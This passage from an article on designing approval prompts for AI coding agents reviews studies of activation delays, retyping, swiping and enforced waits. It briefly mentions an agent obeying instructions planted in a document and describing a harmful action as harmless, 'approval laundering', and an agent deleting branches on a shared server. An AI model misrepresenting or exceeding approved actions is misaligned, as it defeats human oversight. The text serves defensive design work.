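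For real keypresses, the program should empty the terminal's input queue when it shows the prompt, and only then start the delay. The terminal holds keypresses in this queue, or buffer, until a program reads them. If the person is still typing a message while the program is busy preparing the prompt, those keys can otherwise reach the prompt once it appears.

The permission dialog in Crush, the open-source agent, doesn't accept an answer until 200 milliseconds have passed without a keypress. This helps people who look at the keyboard as they type, since they may not see a prompt for several seconds and a fixed delay would end while they were still typing. But 200 milliseconds is also the average time between keypresses for someone who types 60 words a minute, counting five characters to a word. For anyone slower, an ordinary gap between letters can end the pause, and the next letter may be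 an "a", which approves the request, or an "s", which approves it for the whole session.

Klukas capped the pause to keep a held-down key from blocking the dialog indefinitely, so the dialog eventually accepts keys even if the person is still typing. Charm's *Friday patch*, a release note from the company that makes Crush, gives the pause as up to 350 milliseconds. The pause starts only when the dialog opens, not when a terminal window regains focus. If a second dialog opens on top and then closes, the code clears the timer, and the permission dialog underneath accepts keys immediately. Firefox's developers had to fix a similar gap in 2016 and 2017.

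A pause of 0.5 to 1 second without typing, restarted whenever the prompt regains focus, would fit the browser evidence better. People who read the request would hardly notice it, because reading takes longer. This range is an extrapolation from mouse clicks to typing, because the agent makers' release notes and users' bug reports do not include rates of accidental approval before and after a change.

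Because any delay can run out too early, the choice of key also matters. Enter is a poor choice for approval in a tool where people press it to send every message. In Crush, Enter confirms whichever option is selected, and the first option is selected by default. The small dialog on pkg.go.dev starts with deny selected, so a stray Enter refuses the request. But it also accepts single letters as answers, which a person in the middle of a sentence can type by accident. A key combination that does not occur in ordinary typing would be safer. Requiring the mouse would also stop stray keypresses, but a commenter on Ruderman's post objected that it would exclude people who cannot use one.

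Accidental refusals do less damage than accidental approvals, but they still interrupt work. In *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command*, a Cursor user found that the keypress that sent a message also canceled a command they wanted to run. It therefore makes sense for agent prompts to ignore every answer during the delay, including refusals, even though Firefox's developers left the cancel button active.

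A tool can also avoid the race by not opening the prompt while the person is typing or clicking. One Cursor user suggested that the request should wait until the person has sent the message they are writing. In 2004, Ruderman proposed something similar for browsers, in which a small indicator would show that a site wanted to install software and the dialog would open only when the person clicked it. Nobody would then have to choose a delay. With an agent, the drawback is that work stops until the person notices the indicator. Whichever method a tool uses, it should preserve the unfinished message. In *UI Bug*, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, reported that each approval request erased the text they were typing.

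The prompt also has to be fully visible before an answer counts, as Huang and colleagues required of a button. Anthropic has applied this rule to one part of Claude Code, a list of recently blocked actions that a person can still approve. According to Anthropic's release notes, since October 30, 2026, the program has not accepted approvals from that list if the person cannot read the whole action, for instance because the terminal window is too short.

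### Deliberate clicks on the wrong button

Activation delays protect against unintended clicks, but they don't help people understand the request. Huang and colleagues ran one version of their clicking game without a fake pointer or timing tricks. After a series of harmless buttons with labels such as "great" and "awesome", a webcam permission dialog appeared as the next thing to click, and 69 of 71 people clicked Allow.

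In the version of the game defended by a one-second entry delay, only 1 of 71 people clicked the Like button the first time the pointer reached it, but 45 eventually clicked it. Huang and colleagues' logs show many people moving the pointer around the button for several seconds before they clicked. Some may have wanted to finish the game, and others may not have minded clicking or may not have understood what the button did.

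The harmless buttons in the game trained people to ignore what a button meant, and routine agent prompts can do the same. A programmer who has stopped reading the prompts may approve a dangerous command with a deliberate keypress several seconds after the prompt appears, and an activation delay will not prevent that.

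## Requiring people to swipe over or retype the decisive text

A prompt can catch that keypress only if it makes the programmer look back at the request. Required interaction is meant to do this by adding a small task before approval, such as running the pointer along a recipient's address or typing the name of the folder the agent would delete. A stray Enter cannot complete either task, so required interaction should also prevent most accidental approvals.

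In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) compared swiping and retyping with highlights, animations and enforced waits in three online experiments. None of the experiments involved AI agents, but they are still the most detailed tests of requiring people to swipe over or retype text.

### Friction that starts when the person moves to approve

The first experiment imitated the Windows dialog for installing software. The dialog named the software's publisher, the decisive field, and let people install or cancel. Each version drew attention to the publisher's name in a different way.

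| Design | What it does |
|---|---|
| High contrast | Shows the name in yellow on black, following a US standard for warning signs |
| Highlight | Moves a yellow band from the words "this publisher" in the install option to the name over two seconds |
| Highlight and wait | Adds a wait, so that the install option works only five seconds after the highlight starts moving |
| Reveal | Hides the name, then fades the letters back in over four seconds before the install option works |
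| Request | Opens a small popup that asks the person to look at the name and click OK |
| Swipe | Makes the person move the pointer over the name from left to right |
| Retype | Makes the person type the name, with pasting switched off |

Apart from high contrast, these designs start only when the person moves the pointer onto the install option, so someone who wants to cancel can do so at once. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (Bravo-Lillo, 2014), a dissertation that covers the same experiments, calls them "peril-sensitive". The timing probably also helps attention, because someone who has just moved the pointer there is likely to be looking at the dialog. In a terminal, the first press of the approve key could start the task instead.

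The drawback is that people who have already read the name must do the task anyway. The task may also make people warier in general, so Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested each design with a harmless request as well as a suspicious one.

### Software from "Miicr0s0ft"

The researchers hired people on Mechanical Turk to review three online games, without mentioning security. They secretly ran the third game's website, which announced that the game needed Microsoft's Silverlight plugin and pretended to download it. An installation dialog then listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra i and zeros in place of the o's, for others. In all, 2,277 people saw the dialog, once each.

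Afterward, the researchers asked people to pick the publisher's name from a list. The last column of the table shows how many people installed the suspicious software and could not identify its publisher.

| Design | Installed suspicious software | Installed genuine software | Installed suspicious software without knowing the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) | 44 (51%) |
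| Request | 53 of 97 (55%) | 60 of 88 (68%) | 45 (46%) |
| High contrast | 37 of 94 (39%) | 71 of 110 (65%) | 30 (32%) |
| Highlight | 40 of 94 (43%) | 64 of 92 (70%) | 32 (34%) |
| Highlight and wait | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) | 14 (15%) |
| Reveal | 31 of 104 (30%) | 54 of 97 (56%) | 25 (24%) |
| Swipe | 31 of 86 (36%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 22 (26%) |
| Highlight, then swipe | 30 of 95 (32%) | 62 of 92 (67%) | 20 (21%) |
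| Retype | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) | 8 (8%) |

With the plain dialog, people installed the suspicious software almost as often as the genuine software, so the publisher's name made little difference. Retyping and the highlight with a wait each cut suspicious installs by about half but genuine installs by only about four percentage points, so most of the change came from better judgment. Swiping alone did not beat the plain dialog by a statistically significant margin, but swiping after the highlight did.

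High contrast worked nearly as well as retyping without slowing anyone down, and so did simply shortening the wording of the two options. With the shorter wording, 47 of 97 people installed the suspicious software and 77 of 100 installed the genuine software. A clearer dialog may therefore achieve about as much as an extra task the first time people see it.

Retyping had its largest effect on whether people knew who published the software. Only 8% installed the suspicious software without being able to name its publisher, compared with 51% for the plain dialog. One likely reason is that the retyping dialog checks the spelling. Someone who misreads "Miicr0s0ft" as "Microsoft" will type "Microsoft", and the install option will stay disabled until they find the difference.

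But 23 of the 96 people who were shown the retyping dialog installed the software and could still correctly identify the fake publisher afterward, compared with 9 of the 87 who saw the plain dialog. Some may have been curious about what would happen. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A person who approves an agent's command may similarly believe that a sandbox or a backup will protect them, and reading the command more carefully will not correct that belief if it is wrong.

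### Longer waits and fewer safe approvals

The second experiment used the same story, but the game now asked for permission to use the computer's storage, either for a website cookie or for all files and folders. In the table below, the ratio is the share of people who granted the dangerous request divided by the share who granted the safe one. A ratio of 1 means people did not distinguish between the two requests, and a lower ratio is better.

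| Design | Granted dangerous request | Granted safe request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) | 0.88 |
| High contrast | 14 of 37 (38%) | 21 of 34 (62%) | 0.61 |
| Highlight and 5-second wait | 10 of 37 (27%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 0.75 |
| Highlight and 10-second wait | 7 of 37 (19%) | 8 of 34 (24%) | 0.80 |
| Highlight, then reveal | 12 of 37 (32%) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 0.74 |
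| Highlight, then swipe | 10 of 33 (30%) | 17 of 35 (49%) | 0.62 |
| Retype | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 0.31 |

Grants of the dangerous requests fell from 27% with five seconds to 19% with ten, but grants of the safe request fell from 36% to 24%. The second drop is slightly larger in proportion, so the ratio of dangerous to safe grants rose a little. The extra five seconds seem to have made people give up whether or not the request was dangerous. With fewer than 40 people in each group, though, the results are also compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

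Retyping has by far the lowest ratio, but it also reduced how often people granted the safe request, from 57% to 23%. If 10 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, these rates would mean that retyping stopped about four more dangerous requests and blocked about 340 more safe ones. It would probably block fewer safe requests from agents, because people want the work they gave an agent more than these reviewers wanted to play a game.

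The low ratio is also fragile, because one more grant among the 28 people would have raised it from 0.31 to 0.46. The dangerous permission's description was about twice as long as the safe one's, so some people may have refused because of the typing rather than the danger. Retyping beat the plain dialog by a statistically significant margin only when the researchers counted just the people who could not say afterward what they had granted. No other design beat the plain dialog significantly under either way of counting.

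### Noticing a change after many repetitions

Each person in these two experiments saw only one dialog, and new designs look best the first time people see them. For the third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues wanted people to get used to the designs first. Anyone who saw a security dialog over and over would guess what the study was about, so the researchers instead asked 872 people to spend five minutes answering as many popups as they could.

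At first, only the Yes button worked in each popup, and a status line counted the popups so far. The designs drew attention to this line even though it was useless. Then the No button started working and the line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early." The researchers counted how many people pressed No the first time they could.

| Design | Median popups before the change | Pressed No at once | Median time on the last popup before the change |
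|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 14% | 1.1 s |
| Plain, stopped early | 22 | 13% | 1.1 s |
| High contrast | 50 | 15% | 1.0 s |
| Highlight and wait | 15 | 59% | 7.5 s |
| Highlight, then reveal | 15 | 56% | 7.4 s |
| Swipe | 17 | 58% | 5.1 s |
| Highlight, then swipe | 18 | 43% | 4.5 s |
| Retype | 6 | 73% | 15.9 s |

High contrast, which had worked well on a first encounter, was now no better than the plain popup. More than 60% of people shown the plain popup missed the new message at least three times in a row.

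Most groups practiced for a fixed 150 seconds, so those with slower designs saw fewer popups. To check whether this mattered, the researchers stopped one plain group after 22 popups. It did no better than the group that saw 54, so the difference in repetition is unlikely to explain why swiping and the wait worked. The check is weaker for retyping, because that group saw only six popups. Retyping's lead over swiping and over the highlight with a wait was also not statistically significant.

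A year later, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues fixed the number of popups in advance. People saw 1, 3 or 20 before the message changed, and 2,567 people finished the study. These counts are from the dissertation.

| Design | Pressed No after 1 popup | After 3 | After 20 | Median time on the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 of 106 (47%) | 43 of 107 (40%) | 24 of 114 (21%) | 1.2 s |
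| High contrast | 57 of 112 (51%) | 49 of 107 (46%) | 15 of 110 (14%) | 1.0 s |
| Highlight and wait | 89 of 107 (83%) | 86 of 108 (80%) | 65 of 108 (60%) | 6.8 s |
| Reveal | 84 of 109 (77%) | 81 of 103 (79%) | 57 of 104 (55%) | 7.0 s |
| Swipe | 61 of 106 (58%) | 56 of 104 (54%) | 59 of 107 (55%) | 3.9 s |
| Retype | 79 of 112 (71%) | 79 of 104 (76%) | 86 of 99 (87%) | 12.9 s |

The wait helped at every stage, but it didn't slow the decline in attention. Between the first popup and the twentieth, the odds of noticing the change fell by a factor of about 3.3, both with the wait and with the plain popup. The paper's main finding is that the two designs that forced people to interact with the text showed no such decline.

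After 20 popups, swiping was no better than waiting, as 55% of people noticed the change with swiping and 60% with the wait. Swiping had less room to decline because it started lower. It did better only in further groups that answered popups for a longer, fixed time, where 59% noticed the change with swiping and 44% with the wait. Its clearer advantage was speed. The first swipe took a median of 39 seconds, mostly because people had to learn the gesture, but the twentieth took about four.

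The rise for retyping, from 71% to 87%, is suspicious because practice should not make people more attentive to a line that has never mattered. Bravo-Lillo suggests that people grew tired of the task and pressed No because it let them leave. With an agent, someone tired of retyping can switch the prompts off, so the same annoyance could reduce safety.

The Yes button worked only after the person had dragged the pointer across an instruction to press No, or retyped it. After a single practice popup, 45 of 106 people dragged the pointer across the instruction and then pressed Yes. With retyping, 33 of 112 typed it word for word and then pressed Yes. A few may have wanted to continue, and one person in the 2013 experiment said the task was fun. But these figures suggest that people can copy a sentence without acting on its meaning.

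### A replication, and a version with money at stake

In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues tried to reproduce these results by rerunning the plain and swipe designs with the original software and new participants from Mechanical Turk.

| Design and study | Pressed No after 1 popup | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Plain, 2019 | 28 of 99 (28%) | 23 of 104 (22%) | 14 of 94 (15%) |
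| Swipe, 2014 | 58% | 54% | 55% |
| Swipe, 2019 | 51 of 93 (55%) | 41 of 93 (44%) | 32 of 87 (37%) |

Swiping again beat the plain popup at every stage, but this time its success rate fell from 55% to 37%, and the odds of noticing the change roughly halved in both groups between the first popup and the twentieth. The replication supports the claim that swiping helps, but not that it resists habituation. Busse and colleagues concluded that they could not fully replicate the original results. They also measured a slower twentieth swipe, at 4.7 seconds. They did not retest retyping, so the evidence that it resists habituation comes from the original experiments.

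In their second study, some groups among the 1,236 participants had money at stake. Each popup appeared in front of an inspirational quotation and named who had signed it. The researchers told people to accept quotations signed by the University of Bonn and refuse the rest. In the groups with money at stake, each correct acceptance earned 2.5 or 10 cents, up to a total of 50 cents. Accepting a quotation signed by "Unknown" wiped out everything earned so far, while refusing never cost anything. After the study, the researchers offered everyone the full bonus.

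This setup comes closer to approving an agent's actions, because people could gain by saying yes but lose by saying it carelessly. The smaller bonus lowered the rate of wrong choices by about 12 percentage points and the larger one by about 14. Swiping had no clear effect on the error rate in the groups that had practiced on 1 or 3 popups, but lowered it by about 18 points in the groups that had practiced on 20. That drop roughly canceled the 16-point rise that came with the longer practice.

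So swiping helped where it was most needed, although the paper's text describes the benefit as general. During the test, people who had practiced on one popup saw unsigned quotations about half the time, but those who had practiced on 20 saw only three in 41. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of repetition and rarity, and agent prompts combine the two.

Busse and colleagues excluded 504 people who ran out of time and 60 who refused everything, together nearly a third of those they recruited. Excluding the 60 makes it harder to tell whether swiping made people too wary. Applying the rule was also much easier than making most decisions about agents, since the signer's name alone gave the right answer. Still, the effect of the bonus suggests that people may be somewhat more careful with their own files than Anthropic's testers were.

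### Typing a name before deletion, and number matching

Some products already use retyping for rare, destructive actions. GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code, makes people type a repository's name before they can delete it. The tianpan.co blog post *the are you sure confirmation step your users learned to click through* (2026) argues that this works because people can't get past it by clicking "confirm" out of habit. For an agent's riskiest actions, it recommends having the person type the recipient's name, the amount of money or the word "transfer".

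The post offers no measurements, and some of its three suggestions are better than others. A recipient's name changes from one request to the next, so the person has to find it each time. The word "transfer" stays the same, so after a few payments, typing it could become as automatic as pressing Enter, while still taking longer.

GitHub's case is also easier than an agent's, because the person has decided to delete a particular repository before the dialog appears. Typing its name mainly catches slips, such as having the wrong page open. When an agent proposes the action, the person may never have thought about the folder or recipient it names, so they may have nothing to compare with the name they are typing.

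Number matching in login approvals also requires people to retype something, but its purpose is to block attackers who have stolen a password. After someone enters their password, the login page shows a short number, which they must type into an app on their phone to approve the login. An attacker with the password may send repeated requests, hoping the owner will eventually tap "approve", but the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the owner doesn't know what number to enter.

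Copying the number is enough here because knowing it is good evidence that the person approving is also the person logging in. With an agent, the person usually did start the session, but they need to check whether the agent has chosen the right action. Copying a number doesn't help with that, because an agent following instructions planted in a document would show the correct number too.

A matching number could still help in some agent tools. If a person approves requests on a phone while several agents work on different computers, the number would show which session a request belongs to. If other software cannot read the number, requiring it could also prevent that software from answering a prompt, as scheduled tasks could in the Claude Code fault.

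### What an agent prompt should make a person type

The simplest version for an agent would make people retype the command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems and finds that most ask for approval of one command or call at a time, so the text is already on the screen. But the command often reveals little about its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A person could retype it correctly without learning what that code will do.

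Retyping the command's effect would be better. In the case from Anthropic's log, the decisive word in the command was probably "origin", the usual name for the shared server in the version-control program Git. A programmer who knows this might stop at the word, but one who doesn't would copy it without understanding it. If the prompt described the action as deleting branches from the shared server and asked for the words "shared server", both would have a chance to notice the problem.

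The program around the model should work out that description from the command itself. A model that has misunderstood the task may describe its action wrongly, and one following an attacker's instructions may describe it as harmless. The program must also run exactly what the person approved. Hossain and colleagues cite Wang (2026) on "approval laundering", in which the executed action differs from the approved one.

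The options differ in how much a correct entry reveals about the person's judgment.

| What the person types | Example | What a correct entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed word | "delete" | The approval was not a stray keypress |
| The command | `python3 setup.py` | The person can copy the command |
| The decisive value, shown in the prompt | "shared server" | The person has looked at the value |
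| The decisive value, from memory | The amount they expect to pay | The action matches what the person expected |

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did not test a prompt that hides the decisive text and asks the person to supply it. Suppose an agent is about to pay $4,800 on an invoice, and the prompt hides the amount and asks the person to enter it. Someone who expects to pay $480 types that, and the program reports the mismatch. Because the program compares the amounts, the check works even if the person is barely paying attention. But the person needs to know the amount independently, from memory or from the invoice, because copying it from the agent's summary would repeat any mistake the agent made.

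Asking people to type details from memory suits amounts, recipients and server names, because they often know these before the agent starts. It does not suit a temporary file or a long command that the agent has just written. It can also miss a bad action that has the expected recipient. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the user would correctly enter the auditor's address and approve sending report.csv, unaware that the agent had filled it with raw invoice rows.

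At the speeds in the 2013 experiment, a person answering 50 prompts a day would spend about 13 minutes retyping text or about 4 minutes swiping over it, compared with less than a minute for plain prompts. A tool could reduce this time by asking for one short value instead of a sentence. It should also refuse pasted text, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' dialog did, because a person can copy and paste a value without reading it. Many terminals mark pasted text, so the tool can detect it.

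People who use dictation software or cannot type easily would need another way to enter the value. Swiping requires a pointer, so people who cannot use one would also need an alternative. On a phone, the finger would cover the words the swipe is meant to draw attention to.

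## Longer waiting periods before approval

An enforced wait avoids these problems because it requires neither a pointer nor typing. It also gives the person enough time to read a short request and change their mind, but it provides no evidence that they have done either.

There are two accounts of what people do during the wait. In the first, the wait interrupts a habit. A programmer presses the approve button automatically, nothing happens, and they read the command because it is in front of them. In the second, the programmer sees that the button is inactive, checks their email until it works, and still approves the command automatically.

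### What else there is to do

After a major crash at Welwyn Garden City in 1935, British railways introduced a device that made a signalman turn a handle for a couple of minutes before a dangerous maneuver. In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) use this device to explain when a wait should work. Turning the handle gave the signalman time to reconsider, but the wait would not help if he spent it reading a newspaper.

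They argue that people will check their work during a wait if the only alternative is to do nothing. If people have something else to do, they weigh what they could get done against the time it takes to switch away and back, which is roughly fixed. If switching takes two seconds, for example, a three-second wait leaves one second for anything else, while a ten-second wait leaves eight. More people should therefore switch away during longer waits.

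In the first experiment, 32 students sat in a laboratory cubicle and copied six-digit numbers from a list. After typing each number, they could check it before pressing a confirm button, which stayed inactive for zero, three or six seconds. In 16 of each student's 240 entries, the software secretly swapped two digits. Students corrected 34% of these planted errors with no wait, 62% with three seconds and 65% with six. Nobody switched to another window during a wait.

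Gould and colleagues then ran the task online, where people could do other things. They analyzed data from 195 paid workers, each with a fixed wait of zero to ten seconds. Longer waits still helped, but less than in the laboratory. The fitted models imply that a six-second wait cut missed errors by about half in the laboratory and about a quarter online.

Nearly half of the online workers switched to another window or browser tab during at least one wait. The table shows how many switches the researchers' model predicts for one worker over the study's 80 waits.

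| Length of each wait | Predicted switches in 80 waits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 |
| 3.1 s | 2 |
| 4.6 s | 3 |
| 6.5 s | 5 |
| 9.0 s | 10 |

The predicted rate of switching away from the window doubles with about every 2.6 seconds of waiting, but a worker with nine-second waits would still switch in only about one wait out of eight. Across the whole study, the software recorded fewer than 6 switches per 100 waits, yet workers missed about half of the planted errors, so most of the misses must have followed waits in which the worker stayed in the window. Gould and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to switching. Some workers may have picked up a phone, which the software could not detect, but others may have looked at the screen without comparing the numbers.

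The workers described their own behavior more favorably, and at least half strongly agreed that they had used the wait to check their entries. Most also found the inactive button frustrating, and longer waits frustrated them more.

People who approve agent actions probably have more reason to look away than the workers did, who had instructions to check and could see the correct number on the screen. A programmer may have another agent running in the next window and nothing to compare the command with. But the programmer's own files are at stake, and Gould and colleagues suggest that motivated people checking familiar values might need even shorter waits.

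### Delay with and without engagement

If waiting helps, the benefit could come from the delay itself or from the thinking that some people do during it. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the two in an experiment with 398 people. Everyone wrote a short essay on the four-day workweek from summaries of four sources. Then, without AI help, they judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained an error.

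One group wrote the essay without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. The other two groups began with an assistant that gave guidance but would not write the essay. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, a mode that would write text became available once the person's draft contained a position and an argument for it. In the delay-only group, each person was due to get that mode at the same time as a matched member of the Engage-to-Unlock group, whatever they had written.

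| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Delay only | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 94 | 107 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Total minutes | 43.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 45.4 |
| Messages sent to the assistant | | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of essay copied from the assistant | | 47% | 25% | 27% |

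Delay alone seems to account for some of the differences. Both groups with delayed access spent over four minutes longer writing than the chatbot group and copied much less of the assistant's text. Su and colleagues did not test the delay-only group against the chatbot group, but the delay-only group's figures are close to those for Engage-to-Unlock. Engage-to-Unlock participants also reported more effort than chatbot users (5.15 versus 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but not detectably more than the delay-only group.

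The main advantage of engagement over delay was speed. Engage-to-Unlock participants judged the passages about three minutes faster than the delay-only group, with no significant difference in accuracy. In every group, people judged 62% to 66% of passages correctly. When they spotted an error, Engage-to-Unlock participants identified its type 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the delay-only group and 78% for chatbot users. Only the difference from chatbot users was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that engagement improves judgment more than delay does.

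A timer reveals little about what someone has done. In the study's delay-only group, the writing mode unlocked for 60 people before they submitted their essays. When it unlocked, only 22 of them had written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. A timed approve button has the same weakness because it becomes active whether or not the person has studied the request.

The comparison between delay and engagement is weaker than the rest of the experiment. Su and colleagues assigned people to the first three groups at random but recruited the delay-only group later, so differences between the two sets of recruits could affect this comparison. A software fault also stopped the timer at 20 minutes, which kept 14 of the 94 delay-only participants from getting the writing mode when they should have.

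The setting also differs greatly from a permission prompt. Some delays lasted more than 20 minutes, and people could work on their essays in the meantime with an assistant to guide them, whereas someone waiting for an approve button has only the request to read.

### Before the proposal

In an older experiment, people waited before they saw the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI offered suggestions but picked out the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. One group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them the AI was processing the image. The researchers expected people to use that time to form their own answer and then check the suggestion against it.

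The study compared three designs meant to make people think with two that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of the three, one made people wait for the suggestion, one asked them to decide before seeing it, and one showed it only on request. The table gives the pooled results for 199 people's choices of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs meant to make people think |
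|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The thinking designs made people less likely to follow bad suggestions but hardly changed overall accuracy. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right, which nearly canceled the gain. Part of the effect therefore looks like general wariness of the AI's suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so the results do not show how much the 30-second wait achieved by itself.

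The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire. Those people trusted and liked the designs meant to make them think less than they did the simpler ones. A wait may therefore be least helpful to the people who are least inclined to think about the request.

An agent's permission prompt usually shows the proposed action immediately, so people read the command before they have thought about what it should be. A tool could hide the command for a few seconds, but that would help only someone who already knew what to expect. A person approving a payment can recall the amount they owe, but most people would have nothing to recall when approving a long shell command that the agent has just composed.

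### Slow answers and short reading windows

A wait can also change how people judge the AI. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people complete writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each answer but always used the same model. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how many messages people sent or how often they copied the answers.

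Longer waits improved people's opinion of the chatbot's answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers 5.8 for thoughtfulness with a two-second wait and 6.1 with either of the longer waits. They also found the answers more useful after nine seconds than after two. These differences are small, but nothing about the model justified them. Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay and described its effect, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

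Making people wait before they can approve a permission prompt could be counterproductive. If a dialog shows a spinning symbol for ten seconds before the approve button works, a person may assume that the program is checking the command for danger and approve it with more confidence. The message in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment could have caused a similar mistake, because it implied that the AI was processing an image when the AI was only simulated. Tan and colleagues warn that artificial delays can mislead people about how much reasoning a system has done, and they recommend telling people when a delay is deliberate. A plain label such as "Approval available in 3 seconds. No safety check is running" would at least remove the false impression.

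Only 5 of the 140 people described using the delay productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan their next message. All five had the nine-second wait. Others may have done so without mentioning it, because the question about how the delay had affected them was open-ended. But the people in the study had no answer to inspect while they waited, unlike a person looking at a permission prompt.

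Twelve people said they changed their approach because of the delays, and seven of them had the 20-second wait. Some put more into each message so they could send fewer. Someone using an agent could respond to approval delays in the same way, by telling the agent to put ten commands into one script and ask once. They would wait less, but they would have to check all ten commands at once for a dangerous one.

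Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested a time limit on viewing, the reverse of an enforced wait. Their Timer Lockout design hid the chatbot's answer until the user moved a slider, showed it for 15 seconds and then hid it again. Users could reveal it as often as they liked but could not copy it. The 24 participants tried this design, five other kinds of friction and an ordinary chatbot, writing a paragraph of 50 to 80 words each time.

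With Timer Lockout, people remembered more of what they had written than with the ordinary chatbot, and they felt the writing was more their own. Having to put the answer into their own words may explain this better than the time limit. Timer Lockout also raised frustration almost as much as any of the six designs. One participant became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of the topic, and another called losing the text before finishing it "a waste of time".

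One participant adapted by requesting the information in single sentences that would fit into the 15 seconds, and another gave up on the chatbot and wrote the paragraph alone. Giving up made sense because all six kinds of friction made the task take longer on average than writing without AI. If approving an agent's actions takes longer than doing the work by hand, people have little reason to keep using the agent with its approval prompts switched on.

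Chen and Gero also tried designs that withheld the answer for a long time, but dropped them before the study. They thought such delays were too long for the quick exchanges of a chat and likely to feel punitive. Programming agents can ask for permission as often as people exchange messages with a chatbot.

### After the decision

A tool can let the person approve immediately and then delay the action, rather than delaying the approve button. In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues developed designs for Facebook that encouraged people to think before sharing a post they would regret. One idea was to hold a post briefly before publishing it.

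In a six-week field trial with 28 Facebook users, people found a delay before posting both beneficial and annoying. A reminder of who would see the post prevented unintended disclosures without much burden. Showing people relevant information may therefore work better than only making them wait, though the trial was too small to settle this.

A delay after approval would suit agent actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. The person could move on to other work while a cancel button stayed on the screen, and the agent could continue with steps that did not depend on the email. The delay lets people cancel if they notice a mistake just after approving. It does little for someone who approved the request without reading it, because they have no reason to look at it again.

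### How long, and what to do meanwhile

For a short request, a wait of about three to five seconds has the best support. A three-second wait produced nearly all of the improvement in Gould and colleagues' laboratory, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found no clear gain from ten seconds over five. This range is extrapolated from experiments on copying numbers and on website dialogs, none of which tested an enforced wait before a dangerous agent command.

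The total waiting time also grows with each prompt. Someone who answers 50 prompts in a day would spend about 4 minutes on five-second waits, or 25 minutes on 30-second waits. No wait makes up for a prompt that leaves out the decisive information, as the short descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' study did.

A tool could make switching away less rewarding by running the timer only while its window has focus. Someone who left to read email would still have to wait out the remaining seconds when they returned. Gould and colleagues' software detected when a worker left the page, and the same signal could pause a countdown. However, the timer could not detect a person looking at a phone, and it might irritate people who left to look up what the command does. The dialog would need to let them do that without losing time, perhaps by opening the relevant file beside the request.

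The wait would be more useful if it gave people something new to consider. In the case from Anthropic's log, where the agent tried to delete branches from a shared server, the program could use the wait to fetch the list of branches and the name of the last person to work on each. A programmer who expected to delete their own old work would then see their colleagues' names. The delay would also be honest, since the program would be doing real work. Tan and colleagues note that delays from genuine computation may need little justification.

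Another option, suggested by Tan and colleagues, is to fill a pause with a short question about what the person expects the answer to contain. Before a deletion, a tool could prompt the person to estimate how many branches they will lose, then show the actual number. Someone who answers 5 and sees 40 has a reason to stop, even if they don't understand the command. The question would become tiresome if it appeared before every routine action, and people might start typing any number to get past it.

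Su and colleagues' design suggests letting people end the wait early by showing they have engaged with the request. For example, the approve button could unlock after eight seconds, or as soon as the person correctly picks the affected server from a short list. People who had already read the request would wait less, and those who could not easily use a pointer or keyboard could let the timer run out. But people who preferred not to read the request could also wait out the timer, so the early exit would encourage attention but not require it.

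## Timed reading and comprehension tests in consent screens

A stricter tool could remove the option of waiting and use a comprehension gate, which lets people agree only after they correctly answer questions about what they are agreeing to. Milder kinds of forced reading keep the text on screen for a set time or make people scroll to the end. Most of the evidence on both comes from privacy policies, software licenses and consent forms for medical research, which people also tend to accept without reading.

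### Six ways to show one privacy policy

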